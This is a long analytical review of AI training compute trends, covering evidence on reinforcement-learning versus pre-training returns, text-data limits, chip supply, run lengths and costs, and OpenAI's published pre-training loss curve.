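Most of the choices that Khatri and colleagues tested, such as how to average errors across tokens or order the problems, mainly changed how quickly the model approached its ceiling. A few changed the ceiling itself. Calculating the model's last layer at higher precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Longer attempts and larger batches also raised it but slowed early progress, so the best recipe in a short test may not be the best in a long run.

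The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) reports that model size mattered most. A larger model, which activates 17 billion parameters per token, matched an 8-billion-parameter model with one sixth of the RL compute, and then passed it. This is good evidence that a better base model makes RL more productive, but the comparison leaves out the compute used to pre-train the larger model. A developer who already has the larger model should clearly use it, but one deciding whether to build it needs to count the compute for both pre-training and RL.

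Later work makes the ceiling look harder to predict. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that the S-curve usually flattens only late in training, at a point most runs don't reach. Before then, a simpler rule fits about equally well: each time compute is multiplied by a given factor, the score rises by the same amount. Both fits explain more than 99% of the variation on average, so a developer in the middle of a run can't tell from the fit whether a ceiling is close. Forecasts in mathematics were reliable up to twice the compute already used, while those in coding and planning were noisier. Such forecasts are useful for managing a run but are little guide to results at ten times the compute, let alone at Ord's factor of a million.

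The best algorithm can also change with scale. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic or Not to Critic*, compared GRPO with PPO across more than 1,200 training runs. PPO trains a second network, the critic, to estimate how well an attempt is going before it ends. Training the critic was worthwhile when compute was limited, but with large budgets GRPO could match PPO using less compute. On longer and more complex tasks, GRPO needed larger batches before it caught up. Developers therefore can't safely choose a method for a huge run from small experiments alone. For the same reason, one curve from 2024 is weak evidence of the slope OpenAI gets today.

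### Does RL create abilities or draw them out?

A language model can give different answers to the same question on different attempts. A base model may solve a problem once in 200 tries, and RL may raise that to once in two. Users would notice a large improvement, although the base model could already find the solution. If RL can only make such solutions more frequent, the base model limits which problems the model can solve after RL, and lasting growth through RL requires larger or better base models.

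*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with versions trained by RL on mathematics, coding and visual reasoning. It measured pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. The RL versions solved more problems with one attempt, but the base models caught up and then overtook them with dozens or hundreds of attempts. RL had made the models better at choosing among reasoning paths the base models could already produce, but had narrowed the range of paths they tried. Distillation from a stronger model, by contrast, did add new solutions.

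Pass@k favors the base model, because a model that succeeds in only 0.5% of attempts has a 72% chance of at least one success in 256. On a test with whole-number answers, some of those successes may be lucky guesses. Yue and colleagues checked some of the written reasoning by hand and found valid solutions, so luck alone doesn't explain the result. A larger limitation is that the RL runs were short and used fairly small open models. The finding applies to RL as people commonly did it in early 2025, and may not predict well what RL can do with as much compute as pre-training.

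In *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025), Nvidia researchers trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps, longer than usual, on about 136,000 problems in mathematics, code, science and logic puzzles. RL algorithms often penalize a model for moving too far from a reference copy, so the team periodically replaced that copy with a newer one to let learning continue. The trained model solved some tasks that the starting model had failed in every attempt. The gains were largest where the starting model was weak. On some mathematics tests where it was already strong, training lowered success over many attempts, much as Yue and colleagues had found.

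ProRL is strong evidence that RL does not have a fixed ceiling in every field. But its starting model had learned to reason by distillation from R1 and had only 1.5 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, so it doesn't show how much RL would improve a frontier base model.

Neither study controlled what the models had learned in pre-training. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, trained small models from scratch on synthetic reasoning problems, so they knew exactly what each model had seen. RL produced new ability when the problems were slightly beyond what pre-training had taught. It added little when the model had already mastered the problems or when they were far too hard for it. After RL, models could apply a skill in a new setting, but only if pre-training had included a small amount of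 material from that setting. These results help explain the earlier disagreement, since ProRL's gains came mostly where the starting model had room to improve.

GRPO can learn from a task only if the model succeeds at least once in a group of attempts. A model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts has a 6% chance of at least one success in a group of 64. If better pre-training raises its success rate to one in 100, the chance becomes 47%. The base model therefore affects which tasks RL can use. Developers can partly overcome this limit by starting with easier tasks and making them harder as the model improves, which is probably why the boundary between usable and unusable tasks moves with training.

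RL and pre-training also seem to improve different things. Epoch AI notes that models have quickly become better at problems they must solve without writing out their reasoning, and that RL doesn't seem to be the cause. A model that can solve more without written reasoning needs fewer tokens per attempt, so RL takes less compute too. On this evidence, a developer with a weak base model can gain a lot from RL alone for a while, but cannot expect it to replace pre-training.

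### Dividing compute between the two stages

No published study has measured the best division of compute between pre-training and RL at frontier scale. Zhang, Neubig and Yue offer some evidence from small models. They got better results by splitting a fixed compute budget between mid-training and RL than by using it all for RL. Mid-training is further next-token training on material close to the RL tasks.

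A simple model shows what Ord's estimate would imply. It assumes that each tenfold increase in pre-training compute adds a fixed amount to an AI model's ability, each tenfold increase in RL compute adds a smaller fixed amount, and neither affects the other. If RL needs *m* times as many tenfold increases for the same gain, the best share of compute for RL is 1/(1 + *m*), whatever the total.

| Estimate of *m* | RL increase worth as much as 100 times the pre-training | Best share for RL |
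|---|---|---|
| 1 (equal returns) | 100 times | 50% |
| 1.5 (Jacob's lower guess) | 1,000 times | 40% |
| 2 (Jacob's upper guess) | 10,000 times | 33% |
| 3 (Ord) | 1,000,000 times | 25% |

Even with Ord's pessimistic figure, RL should take a quarter of the compute, far more than its share in the first reasoning models. His estimate therefore doesn't imply that developers put too much compute into RL, but it does imply that they shouldn't rely on RL for all further growth. If a developer starts from the best split and raises total compute fivefold, putting all the extra compute into RL would achieve 44% of the gain available from raising both stages together. Putting it all into pre-training would achieve 86%. With Jacob's lower guess, the figures are 60% and 76%.

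The model doesn't account for a possible shortage of pre-training data, or for skills that RL can teach but ordinary text doesn't contain. Both would raise RL's share of compute. A commenter on Ord's essay argued that even if RL should get only 5% of a 1e28 FLOP budget for skills that either stage can teach, it might get 70% in practice for skills that only RL can teach. The commenter made up those percentages, but the argument is sound. Using office software, for example, requires a sequence of actions and corrections that people seldom write down.

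The commenter also doubted that the best ratio would stay constant as budgets grow. It stays constant here only because the model assumes logarithmic returns. With other curves, RL's share could move towards nearly all of the compute or almost none. Developers' practice doesn't settle the question, because the share of compute they give to RL varies widely, as do their base models, tasks and chips.

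### One speed-up or a lasting one?

If RL gave a single boost, benchmark progress should have jumped or sped up when reasoning models arrived and later returned to its old pace. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) tests this better than AIME alone. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* first found that growth in the best ECI score sped up by 90% in April 2024. It also found that growth in the length of software tasks that models can complete, as measured by the evaluator METR, sped up by 40% in October 2024.

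Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) then compared eight possible curves by how well each predicted later data. Progress sped up on the ECI, METR's task lengths and an index of mathematics tests. Overall, the best description was two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Progress didn't speed up on the fourth measure, WeirdML, which gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. That could support Ord's worry about breadth, since developers hadn't aimed RL at this kind of setting, but WeirdML had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

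By September 2026, Epoch AI estimated the pace of progress at 14 ECI points a year since o1, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. The best score rose at about 15 points a year from o1-mini in September 2024 to GPT-5 in August 2025, and at the same rate from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. This rules out a one-time jump followed by a return to the old trend. It's harder to rule out that RL sped up progress for a while and something else then took over.

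A rough calculation makes that possibility plausible. The tenfold increase in RL compute from o1 to o3 came with a gain of 4.4 points. If every tenfold increase adds as much, tenfold growth every four months would add about 13 points a year, close to the pace Epoch AI measured. Fivefold growth a year, about the most that developers could sustain once RL compute caught up with pre-training compute, would add only 3 points a year. Since the index has kept its pace, either later RL has been much more effective than the step from o1 to o3, or larger base models and better methods have made up the difference. One pair of models isn't enough to establish how much a tenfold increase adds, and part of the gain from o1 to o3 probably came from better methods, so compute probably contributed even less.

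The blogger nostalgebraist (2026) looked at each company's progress separately in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in mid-to-late 2024, and Anthropic's doubled in late 2025. Each company sped up only once, but the industry-wide record could look like one continuous fast trend because it follows whichever company is ahead. nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic's speed-up came from large-scale reasoning RL, which arrived there later than at OpenAI.

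The timing has some support, since Anthropic's reported plans to spend heavily on RL environments date from September 2025. But Anthropic released a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, so the explanation requires that its RL did not become large until months later. The size of Anthropic's speed-up is also uncertain. On Epoch AI's scores, its best models gained about 13 points a year from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, and about 18 points a year from then to Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, an increase of 40%. If the earlier rate is measured from Claude 3.7 Sonnet instead, it is about 9 points a year, and the later rate is double that.

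METR explains Anthropic's gain differently. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's capabilities have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks most of that acceleration probably comes from AI systems doing research and development. If so, the gain doesn't depend on a one-time catch-up in RL and could continue. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) replotted METR's data and found that a jump with Mythos, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one, also fits well, so a larger base model could explain part of the change. Anthropic began using more RL, a larger base model and AI-assisted research all within about a year, and the index can't separate their effects.

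The steady industry-wide pace may come from a series of temporary gains. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, argues in a blog post that better RL environments are already part of the trend, because companies sustain progress by moving effort from one source of improvement to the next. If so, a straight line on the index is compatible with Ord's view that the RL gains requiring little compute run out. The line would stay straight only while developers kept finding something else worth scaling up.

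## Whether data, chips and time allow growth at the old rate

Fivefold annual growth from GPT-6 Astra's estimated 9.4e26 FLOP would mean a run of about 5e27 FLOP in September 2027 and 2.3e28 a year later. A larger pre-training run needs more text as well as more chips. More RL doesn't need the extra text, but it needs chips, time and money just as much.

### How much text a larger run needs

In *Slowdown After 2028*, Nesov (2025) considers a pre-training run of 4e27 FLOP, which he thought OpenAI's Abilene site could support in 2026. The model is a sparse mixture of experts that uses one in 32 of its parameters for each token. Meta found that about 40 tokens per parameter was best for Llama 3, a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token. Research on sparse models suggests that one this sparse needs about six times as many tokens per active parameter, or about 240.

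If a model trains on *r* tokens per active parameter, the rule C ≈ 6ND gives

tokens needed = √(rC/6)

At 240 tokens per active parameter, a training run of 4e27 FLOP needs 400 trillion tokens for a model with 1.7 trillion active parameters. Nesov compares this with the unfiltered Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, which held about 240 trillion tokens before 2023. Alibaba disclosed that it trained Qwen 3 on 36 trillion tokens, and Meta disclosed 40 trillion for Llama 4 Scout.

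The amount of text needed grows with the square root of the ratio of tokens to parameters, so cutting that ratio to a quarter only halves the text. At 60 tokens per parameter, a run with the same compute needs 200 trillion tokens and a model with twice as many active parameters. The last column of the table uses a formula from the research on repetition discussed below.

| Tokens per active parameter | Active parameters | Tokens needed | Passes over a 40-trillion-token set | Passes at which repeated tokens are worth half as much as new ones |
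|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 4.1 trillion | 163 trillion | 4.1 | 6.5 |
| 60 | 3.3 trillion | 200 trillion | 5 | 7.2 |
| 120 | 2.4 trillion | 283 trillion | 7.1 | 8.5 |
| 240 | 1.7 trillion | 400 trillion | 10 | 10.1 |

A developer could get down to 60 by building a denser model, but sparsity saves a lot of compute. By Nesov's figures, a dense model needs six times as much training compute to match a model that uses a thirtieth of its parameters. *Joint MoE Scaling Laws* (2025) also finds that adding experts saves compute and raises the best ratio of tokens to active parameters. But according to *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* (2025), sparse models memorize well but reason worse when there are too few tokens per parameter, so denser models are better when data is limited.

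The other way is to keep the model sparse and make it larger than the ideal size. With the corrected Chinchilla values, doubling the parameters and halving the tokens wastes about 16% of the compute, so a developer with half of the 400 trillion tokens that are ideal for this run could train a model nearly as good. Those values come from dense models, so the estimate is rough for a sparse one. The larger model would also cost about twice as much to serve.

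### Repeating text and writing more of it

Developers can also train on the same text several times. In 2023, Muennighoff and colleagues found that repeating text for up to about four passes, or epochs, was nearly as good as using new text. Nesov reads their results as showing little harm up to five passes and some benefit up to 15. Muennighoff and colleagues also found that training twice on the better half of a data set beat training once on all of it, so repeating good text can be better than adding bad text.

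Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the value of repetition more directly. They trained models of 23 million to 361 million parameters with one to 16 passes, and compared each with models trained once on new text. A token in the second pass was worth 0.87 to 1.02 of a new one. The value then fell, and repeated tokens were on average worth half as much as new ones after about

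2.7 × (tokens per parameter)^0.24

passes. This is the formula behind the table's last column. At 240 tokens per parameter, Nesov's run would need ten passes over 40 trillion tokens, so the 360 trillion repeated tokens would be worth about 180 trillion new ones. At 60 tokens per parameter, it would need only five passes, comfortably below the halfway point.

Repeating text helps only up to a point, however. In Chai and Xiong's fitted curves, the loss for a fixed amount of text reaches a minimum, after which a larger model or more passes makes it worse. With 1 billion distinct tokens, this limit comes at 297 million parameters and 5.6 passes, or about 1e19 FLOP. The best model size and the total number of tokens both grow roughly in proportion to the amount of distinct text, so compute at the limit grows roughly with the square of that amount. This implies limits of about 1.6e28 FLOP for 40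 trillion distinct tokens and 4e29 for 200 trillion. At fivefold annual growth from GPT-6 Astra, pre-training would reach the first limit in mid-2028 and the second in mid-2030. These dates are very uncertain, because even the first requires extending the results to 40,000 times as much text, but they show how much depends on the size of the companies' private data sets.

Sparse models could reach the limit sooner. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) finds that they overfit more to repeated data, memorizing the training text and getting worse at predicting new text. The largest sparse model it tested had 1 billion active parameters out of 8.5 billion in total. In Chai and Xiong's dense models, the harm from repetition grew with the number of extra passes times the number of parameters, divided by the amount of distinct text. If all of a sparse model's parameters count, and not just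 the active ones, the harm for Nesov's model would be about 40 times as large, which would make ten passes a poor plan.

Other experiments also suggest that compute alone cannot replace text. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained models on only 200 million tokens and tuned the number of passes over the data for each model size. Making the model ten times larger lowered the loss by less than 0.1, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) finds that with fixed data and a lot of compute, a larger model with fewer passes does better, contrary to Muennighoff and colleagues' advice to favor smaller models and more passes.

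Researchers are also trying to get more out of each pass over the data. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) presents stronger regularization, which discourages memorizing, as another way to use extra compute. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) tests altering the text on each pass, so the model never sees exactly the same example twice. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026), a language model rewrites each real document several times, for example as an encyclopedia article, and the rewritten versions are mixed with the originals for training. Rewriting uses spare compute to produce more text, and the estimate for the final run may not include that compute. But the public tests are small. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), which compares about 600 models trained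 on natural, synthetic and mixed text, goes only up to 3 billion parameters and 200 billion tokens, a two-thousandth of what Nesov's run would need.

Nesov's 2026 forecast, *Model size scaling in 2023 2031*, makes up for any shortage of data equally through extra passes over the data and a larger model. The 2028 run makes 2.1 passes with 2.1 times the ideal number of active parameters, and even the 2031 run makes only 3.9 passes. But the forecast assumes 200 trillion distinct tokens, of which perhaps only half are text. With 40 trillion, the same rule gives 4.7 passes in 2028 and 8.7 in 2031, with models larger than ideal by the same factors.

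Nobody outside the leading companies knows which figure is closer. A commenter on the forecast said the companies' data sets could be very large if they include images, video and code gathered from users. Another, replying to Nesov's 2025 essay, suspected that data sets of tens of trillions of tokens already repeat much of the same content in different words, and that a model learns little more from twenty explanations of an equation than from ten. If so, large data sets could usefully be repeated fewer times than small ones. Nesov replied that the usual scaling laws already account for this redundancy.

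New writing won't prevent a shortage of training text, because web data grows roughly linearly while training compute grows exponentially (*Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models*, 2025). The shortage will therefore probably make larger pre-training runs less worthwhile towards the end of the decade, perhaps from 2028, but it is unlikely to stop them suddenly. It doesn't directly limit RL, which runs short of good tasks instead.

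### Chip production against training compute

According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Growth may have slowed further, but the evidence isn't statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the main limits on production in 2025 were high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, which joins the parts of a chip together.

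The installed stock has grown somewhat faster than sales, by about 3.3 times a year since 2022 in one Epoch AI estimate. Slower sales growth takes time to show up in the stock, but if sales keep growing 2.5 times a year, the stock's growth must eventually fall to the same rate. It seems to be falling already, since Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts the latest annual increase in the stock at 2.6 times.

If training compute grows fivefold a year while the world's stock of chips grows 2.6 times, a run of fixed length needs nearly twice the share of that stock each year. About 360,000 H100-equivalents, running for three months at a third of their peak speed, would supply GPT-6 Astra's compute. (An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100.) Those 360,000 are about 1% of the chips sold by mid-2026 and, if OpenAI kept growing at its earlier rate, about a tenth of the company's chips at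 that time. In the table, compute grows fivefold a year from GPT-6 Astra's level, and each run lasts three months.

| Years after GPT-6 Astra | Share of the world's chips, if the stock grows 2.6 times a year | Share of OpenAI's chips, if its capacity grows 4 times a year | Share of OpenAI's chips, if its capacity grows 2.5 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 2% | 13% | 20% |
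| 2 | 4% | 16% | 40% |
| 3 | 8% | 20% | 80% |
| 4 | 15% | 24% | more than it has |

Using 8-bit numbers would halve all these shares, which would delay the problem by a year in the last column. World chip production won't stop a single run from following the trend before 2030, provided one company can get enough of the chips. The company's own growth matters more. At fourfold annual growth, OpenAI could stay on the trend for years without giving one run even a quarter of its chips. If its growth fell to the rate of chip sales, it would struggle to do so in the third year.

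The leading companies can grow faster than the industry for a while because they started with a modest share of its chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025, and that the five largest developers used less than half. If two companies start with 20% of the stock and quadruple their capacity each year while the stock triples, their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% after five. The stock is now growing more slowly than that, so fourfold growth would bring their share to 100% in about four years.

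Chips do fewer useful operations per hour in RL than in pre-training, so growth through RL needs more chips for the same FLOP. But chips are improving quickly at the kind of work RL needs. Epoch AI finds that capacity to run AI agents, which depends on memory and the links between chips as well as on speed, grew 4.6 times in a year. Generating attempts at tasks for RL is similar work. If RL benefited to the same degree, its compute could have grown almost fivefold with the same share of the world's chips. This advantage can last only until chips do nearly as many useful operations per hour in RL as in pre-training.

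### Why runs can't keep getting longer

Part of the old growth in training compute came from longer runs. Epoch AI analyzed 38 models and found that the training time of frontier models has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. If runs stop getting longer, compute growth falls from 5 times a year to 5/1.4, or about 3.6 times. A tenfold increase then takes 22 months instead of 17, and after five years the largest run uses less than a fifth of the compute it would have used on the old trend.

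Very long runs are a bad idea because chips and training methods keep improving. Suppose a company has chosen a release date. Starting earlier gives it more computing time but commits it to older chips and methods. If these improve at a combined continuous rate *g*, a run of length *L* is worth

L × e^(−gL)

which is highest when *L* = 1/*g*. Epoch AI assumes that better algorithms improve compute efficiency threefold a year and that chips get 1.35 times as much computing power per dollar each year. Then *g* is ln(3 × 1.35), or 1.40, and the best length is 0.71 years, about 8.6 months. This agrees with Epoch AI's own median, for which it gives a range of 6 to 14 months. On the trend since 2020, runs would reach that length around May 2027, though the range there is wide too, from August 2025 to September 2029.

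Faster progress shortens the best length for a training run. If algorithms improved sixfold a year, the top of Epoch AI's range, the best length would be under six months. A company can reduce the disadvantage of starting early by adding new chips during the run, but it would still be using many of its older methods.

Leading developers may have more room to lengthen their training runs than the average run length suggests. GPT-4's training took about three months, and the runs in Nesov's forecasts are about as long. Extending such a run to nine months would triple its compute, which equals about eight months of growth at the fivefold annual rate. Developers could make this gain only once, and competitors would release newer models during the longer run.

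Time may limit RL even more, because each training step starts from the model that the last one produced. DeepSeek's R1 needed about 8,000 steps. If each step had to wait an hour for the model's attempts to finish, 8,000 steps would take 11 months. Developers can train the model while it generates more attempts, as Cursor does, but the longer the attempts take, the more outdated the model that generated them. This makes it difficult to expand RL by using much longer tasks and many more steps at the same time.

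### Experiments and users need the same chips

At the end of 2025, OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.6 million and Anthropic 1.2 million, according to Epoch AI's median estimates. Reported figures suggest that OpenAI split its compute about evenly between R&D and serving users in 2025, after giving R&D a larger share in 2024.

Final training runs took about a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024. If that proportion held in 2025, they took about 5% of the company's total compute spending. OpenAI could therefore have increased training compute without any new chips. Raising the share from 5% to 25% would increase training compute fivefold, enough for one year of growth on the trend. A second fivefold increase would need more than the company's entire capacity.

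The chips would have to come from experiments or from users. Taking them from experiments would be risky, because developers use experiments to learn how to make a large run work and how to train more efficiently. Taking them from users has become expensive. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them, and that the price of an hour of chip time rose by about 30% between the start of 2026 and May.

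xAI's decision to rent out chips shows how strong this pull can be. It agreed to rent the whole of Colossus 1, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic for up to $15 billion a year. xAI could have used the chips to train a larger model of its own, and evidently thought the rent was worth more.

Both routes are limited because they compete for chips with users and experiments. This may favor RL as a company's next step, because developers can add a moderate amount of RL to an existing model, while a much larger pre-training run ties up many chips for months. But once RL takes as much chip time as pre-training, it is just as hard to fit in.

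### Sites, power and money

Pre-training also needs large sites. Epoch AI found in June 2026 that the record for computing capacity at one site had doubled every seven months since August 2024, or 3.3 times a year. The latest record is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, at SpaceXAI's Colossus 2. Epoch AI expects the largest site by January 2028 to be Meta's Hyperion, with 3.7 million. That would be about 2.5 times the current record after 14 months, compared with four times at the earlier pace.

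Hyperion could perform just under 1e28 FLOP in three months at a third of its peak speed, or 2e28 with 8-bit numbers. A run on the fivefold trend would need about 1.2e28 by April 2028, so one site could still be enough, but the run would take up most or all of it. According to Epoch AI's list, OpenAI's largest planned site for that date, in the United Arab Emirates, would have 2 million H100-equivalents. That would be slightly too few even with 8-bit numbers, so OpenAI would have to combine sites, as it did for GPT-4.5. RL should be easier to spread across sites, since the chips that generate attempts need updated parameters only from time to time.

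The companies' power supply has grown quickly too. OpenAI had 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. It expects "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. Epoch AI uses 12 gigawatts as an illustration, which would mean growth of 2.5 times a year. OpenAI's computing power would grow faster because new chips do more with each watt. Nesov's forecast uses 1 gigawatt for pre-training a 2027 model and 3 gigawatts for a 2028 model. Gigawatt sites take about two years to build, so developers need to have started on most of that capacity already.

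Money becomes a problem soon afterwards. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training has been growing 3.5-fold a year. At that rate, starting from its estimate of $500 million for Grok 4, a leading run would cost about $21 billion in mid-2028, $75 billion in mid-2029 and $260 billion in mid-2030. For comparison, Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's total spending on compute and infrastructure, for all purposes, was running at nearly $40 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026.

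Revenue growth is the best reason to think companies could pay for some of this. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and was reportedly near $45 billion by May. But the companies that build most of the data centers are already financially stretched. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projects that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. They would then have to borrow, draw on savings or find outside investors.

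Worldwide spending on AI chips and data centers was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026. Once the leading developers use most of the world's chips, their training compute can keep growing fourfold a year only if this spending more than doubles each year. Epoch AI thinks that would be possible only if AI dramatically sped up economic growth.

### When growth would have to slow

In *Slowdown After 2028*, Nesov expected the computing power of the largest training systems to keep growing about 3.55-fold a year until around 2028. With funding flat after that, growth would fall to 1.4-fold a year. From 2022 to 2028, training compute would grow about 2,000-fold, and the next 2,000-fold increase would take until 2050.

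Nesov's 2026 forecast puts the slowdown slightly later. In it, training runs grow about fourfold a year until they reach 8e28 FLOP in 2029, but the 2030 run is only 1.25 times as large as the 2029 one. He had been more cautious in between, in a comment beginning *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws*, where he expected training systems of only 2 gigawatts in 2028 and 5 gigawatts some time before the models of 2029 to 2031. His dates have moved by a year or two as companies announced larger plans, but he has consistently expected growth to slow around the end of the decade.

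In *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025), Epoch AI expected growth to slow sooner, because investors want to see returns before they pay for the next expansion and each expansion takes longer than the last. Buying tens of thousands of chips takes about half a year, building a very large data center takes two to three years, and building a new chip factory takes four to five. Epoch AI estimated that every tenfold increase in a company's compute adds about a year of delay, which would move a trillion-dollar cluster from 2030 to about 2035. It thought training compute could still grow fivefold a year for one or two more years if companies gave training a larger share of their compute.

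So far, spending has not slowed in the way that argument implied. OpenAI's compute spending was growing about 2.2 times a year when Epoch AI made the forecast, and the company then planned to triple it in 2026. Companies seem willing to commit to new sites before the last ones have paid for themselves, at least while revenue rises this fast. But chip factories still take a long time to build, and this will matter more once the leading developers can no longer take chips from the rest of the industry.

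Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* says current trends appear set to continue through 2030, but in a May 2026 analysis Epoch AI predicted that the leading companies would be unable to sustain that growth within a few years. Calculations based on chips, run length and cost support the second view for training compute. Growth of about 3.6 to 4 times a year looks feasible until 2028 or 2029, but fivefold growth would also require companies to devote larger shares of their compute to training. Moving from pre-training to RL would ease the shortage of text but not of money.

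It is less clear how far growth would then fall. A commenter on Nesov's 2025 essay argued that chip production would keep expanding by about 1.3 times a year while chips improved by 1.2 times, for overall growth of 1.56 times a year instead of 1.4. Chip makers might also accept lower profits. Nesov answered that eliminating those profits could cut the cost of a training system by about 60% at most, which would shorten the 22 years by less than three. Another commenter thought that if compute growth slowed sharply by 2029, AI progress would not be obviously slower until 2031 or 2032, because developers take time to learn how to use the chips they have.

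## More compute or better use of it: what loss curves and compute estimates show

Slower growth in training compute matters less if developers keep getting more out of each FLOP. This is the basis of a third position, alongside the cases for larger pre-training runs and for more RL: base models can go on improving quickly even if training compute never returns to its old trend. What counts on this view is effective compute, which grows each year by a factor of

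growth in training compute × growth in compute efficiency

Epoch AI usually estimates that efficiency improves threefold a year. At that rate, effective compute grew 15-fold a year when training compute was growing fivefold. If runs stopped getting larger, effective compute would still grow threefold a year, but efficiency would have to improve 15-fold a year to match the old pace.

Until late 2026, outsiders had to guess how good the base models were from the finished products. Then OpenAI, followed by Anthropic, published the pre-training loss of its models.

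### OpenAI's loss record

OpenAI tested all its base models on the same held-out sample of its own code. Cotra and Denain count 13 models, starting with GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, gives more exact values for later models, along with their scores on Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

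| OpenAI model | Year | Pre-training loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 2024 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | 2025 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | 2025 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 2026 | 0.761 | 176.4 |

An OpenAI model that was still unreleased in November 2026 had reached 0.732.

GPT-4's loss of 0.91 means that it gave the correct next token a probability of 40% on average (using the geometric mean). The figure is 41% for o3, 42% for GPT-4.5, and 47% for GPT-6.2 Astra, so most of the improvement since GPT-4 came in 2026.

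The flat stretch has a simple explanation if Kourabi and Patel are right that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the early GPT-5 models on GPT-4o's base model. GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss to three decimal places, and o3's is only 0.002 lower, about what we would expect from one base model with a little further training. Much of the flat stretch would then consist of repeated measurements of the same base model, so it wouldn't show what a larger run could have achieved.

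Toby Ord worries that the measurement itself produced the curve's shape. A change of tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, could do this, for example. Don't Worry About the Vase notes that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used a tokenizer called cl100k and GPT-4o a newer one called o200k, and that OpenAI may not have corrected for the switch. Loss is an average per token, so it depends on how much text a token holds. If the new tokens held 5% more text, a model that predicted the code as well as GPT-4 would have a loss of about 0.96 instead of 0.91, and a real improvement of 5% would not show on the graph.

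This could make the step from GPT-4 to GPT-4o look flatter than it was, but it can't easily explain the fall in 2026. Loss fell 16% from GPT-4o to GPT-6.2 Astra. For a change in tokens to account for all of that, OpenAI would have had to switch again, to tokens holding about 16% less text.

The test data is a more serious problem for the 2026 figures, because the sample is small and contains only code. Raschka gives choosing how much code to train on as an example of the dull work that still improves pre-training. If OpenAI used more code in 2026, loss on code would fall faster than loss on ordinary prose, and the curve would overstate the models' general improvement. Newer models may also have seen more of the programming libraries and habits that appear in OpenAI's code. A second curve measured on books or scientific papers would help settle this, but OpenAI has published only the one on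 code.

### How large the acceleration was

METR fits two straight lines to loss, meeting in February 2026. Loss falls by 0.022 a year before that date and by 0.156 a year after it, which is the source of the widely quoted sevenfold acceleration. But *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), from the Swedish news site Techkoll, reports that METR puts the acceleration at between four and ten times, depending on how one fits the trend.

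Steady progress could hardly produce a change this large. Under the scaling law, the yearly fall in loss is proportional to the reducible loss and to the logarithm of the yearly growth in effective compute. Making loss fall seven times as fast therefore requires raising the growth factor to the seventh power. If the effective compute behind OpenAI's base models had been doubling every year, it would now have to grow 128-fold a year. If it had been growing 15-fold, it would now have to grow more than 100-million-fold. The second case is absurd, so either OpenAI's base models were improving far more slowly before 2026 than the industry's methods and budgets allowed, or the measurements are misleading.

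The first possibility matches gw's account, in which OpenAI fixed its pre-training and then used up a backlog of research and spare chips. gw thinks METR should have included this in its analysis, and calls the main graph "clickbaity" because many people will look only at the graph.

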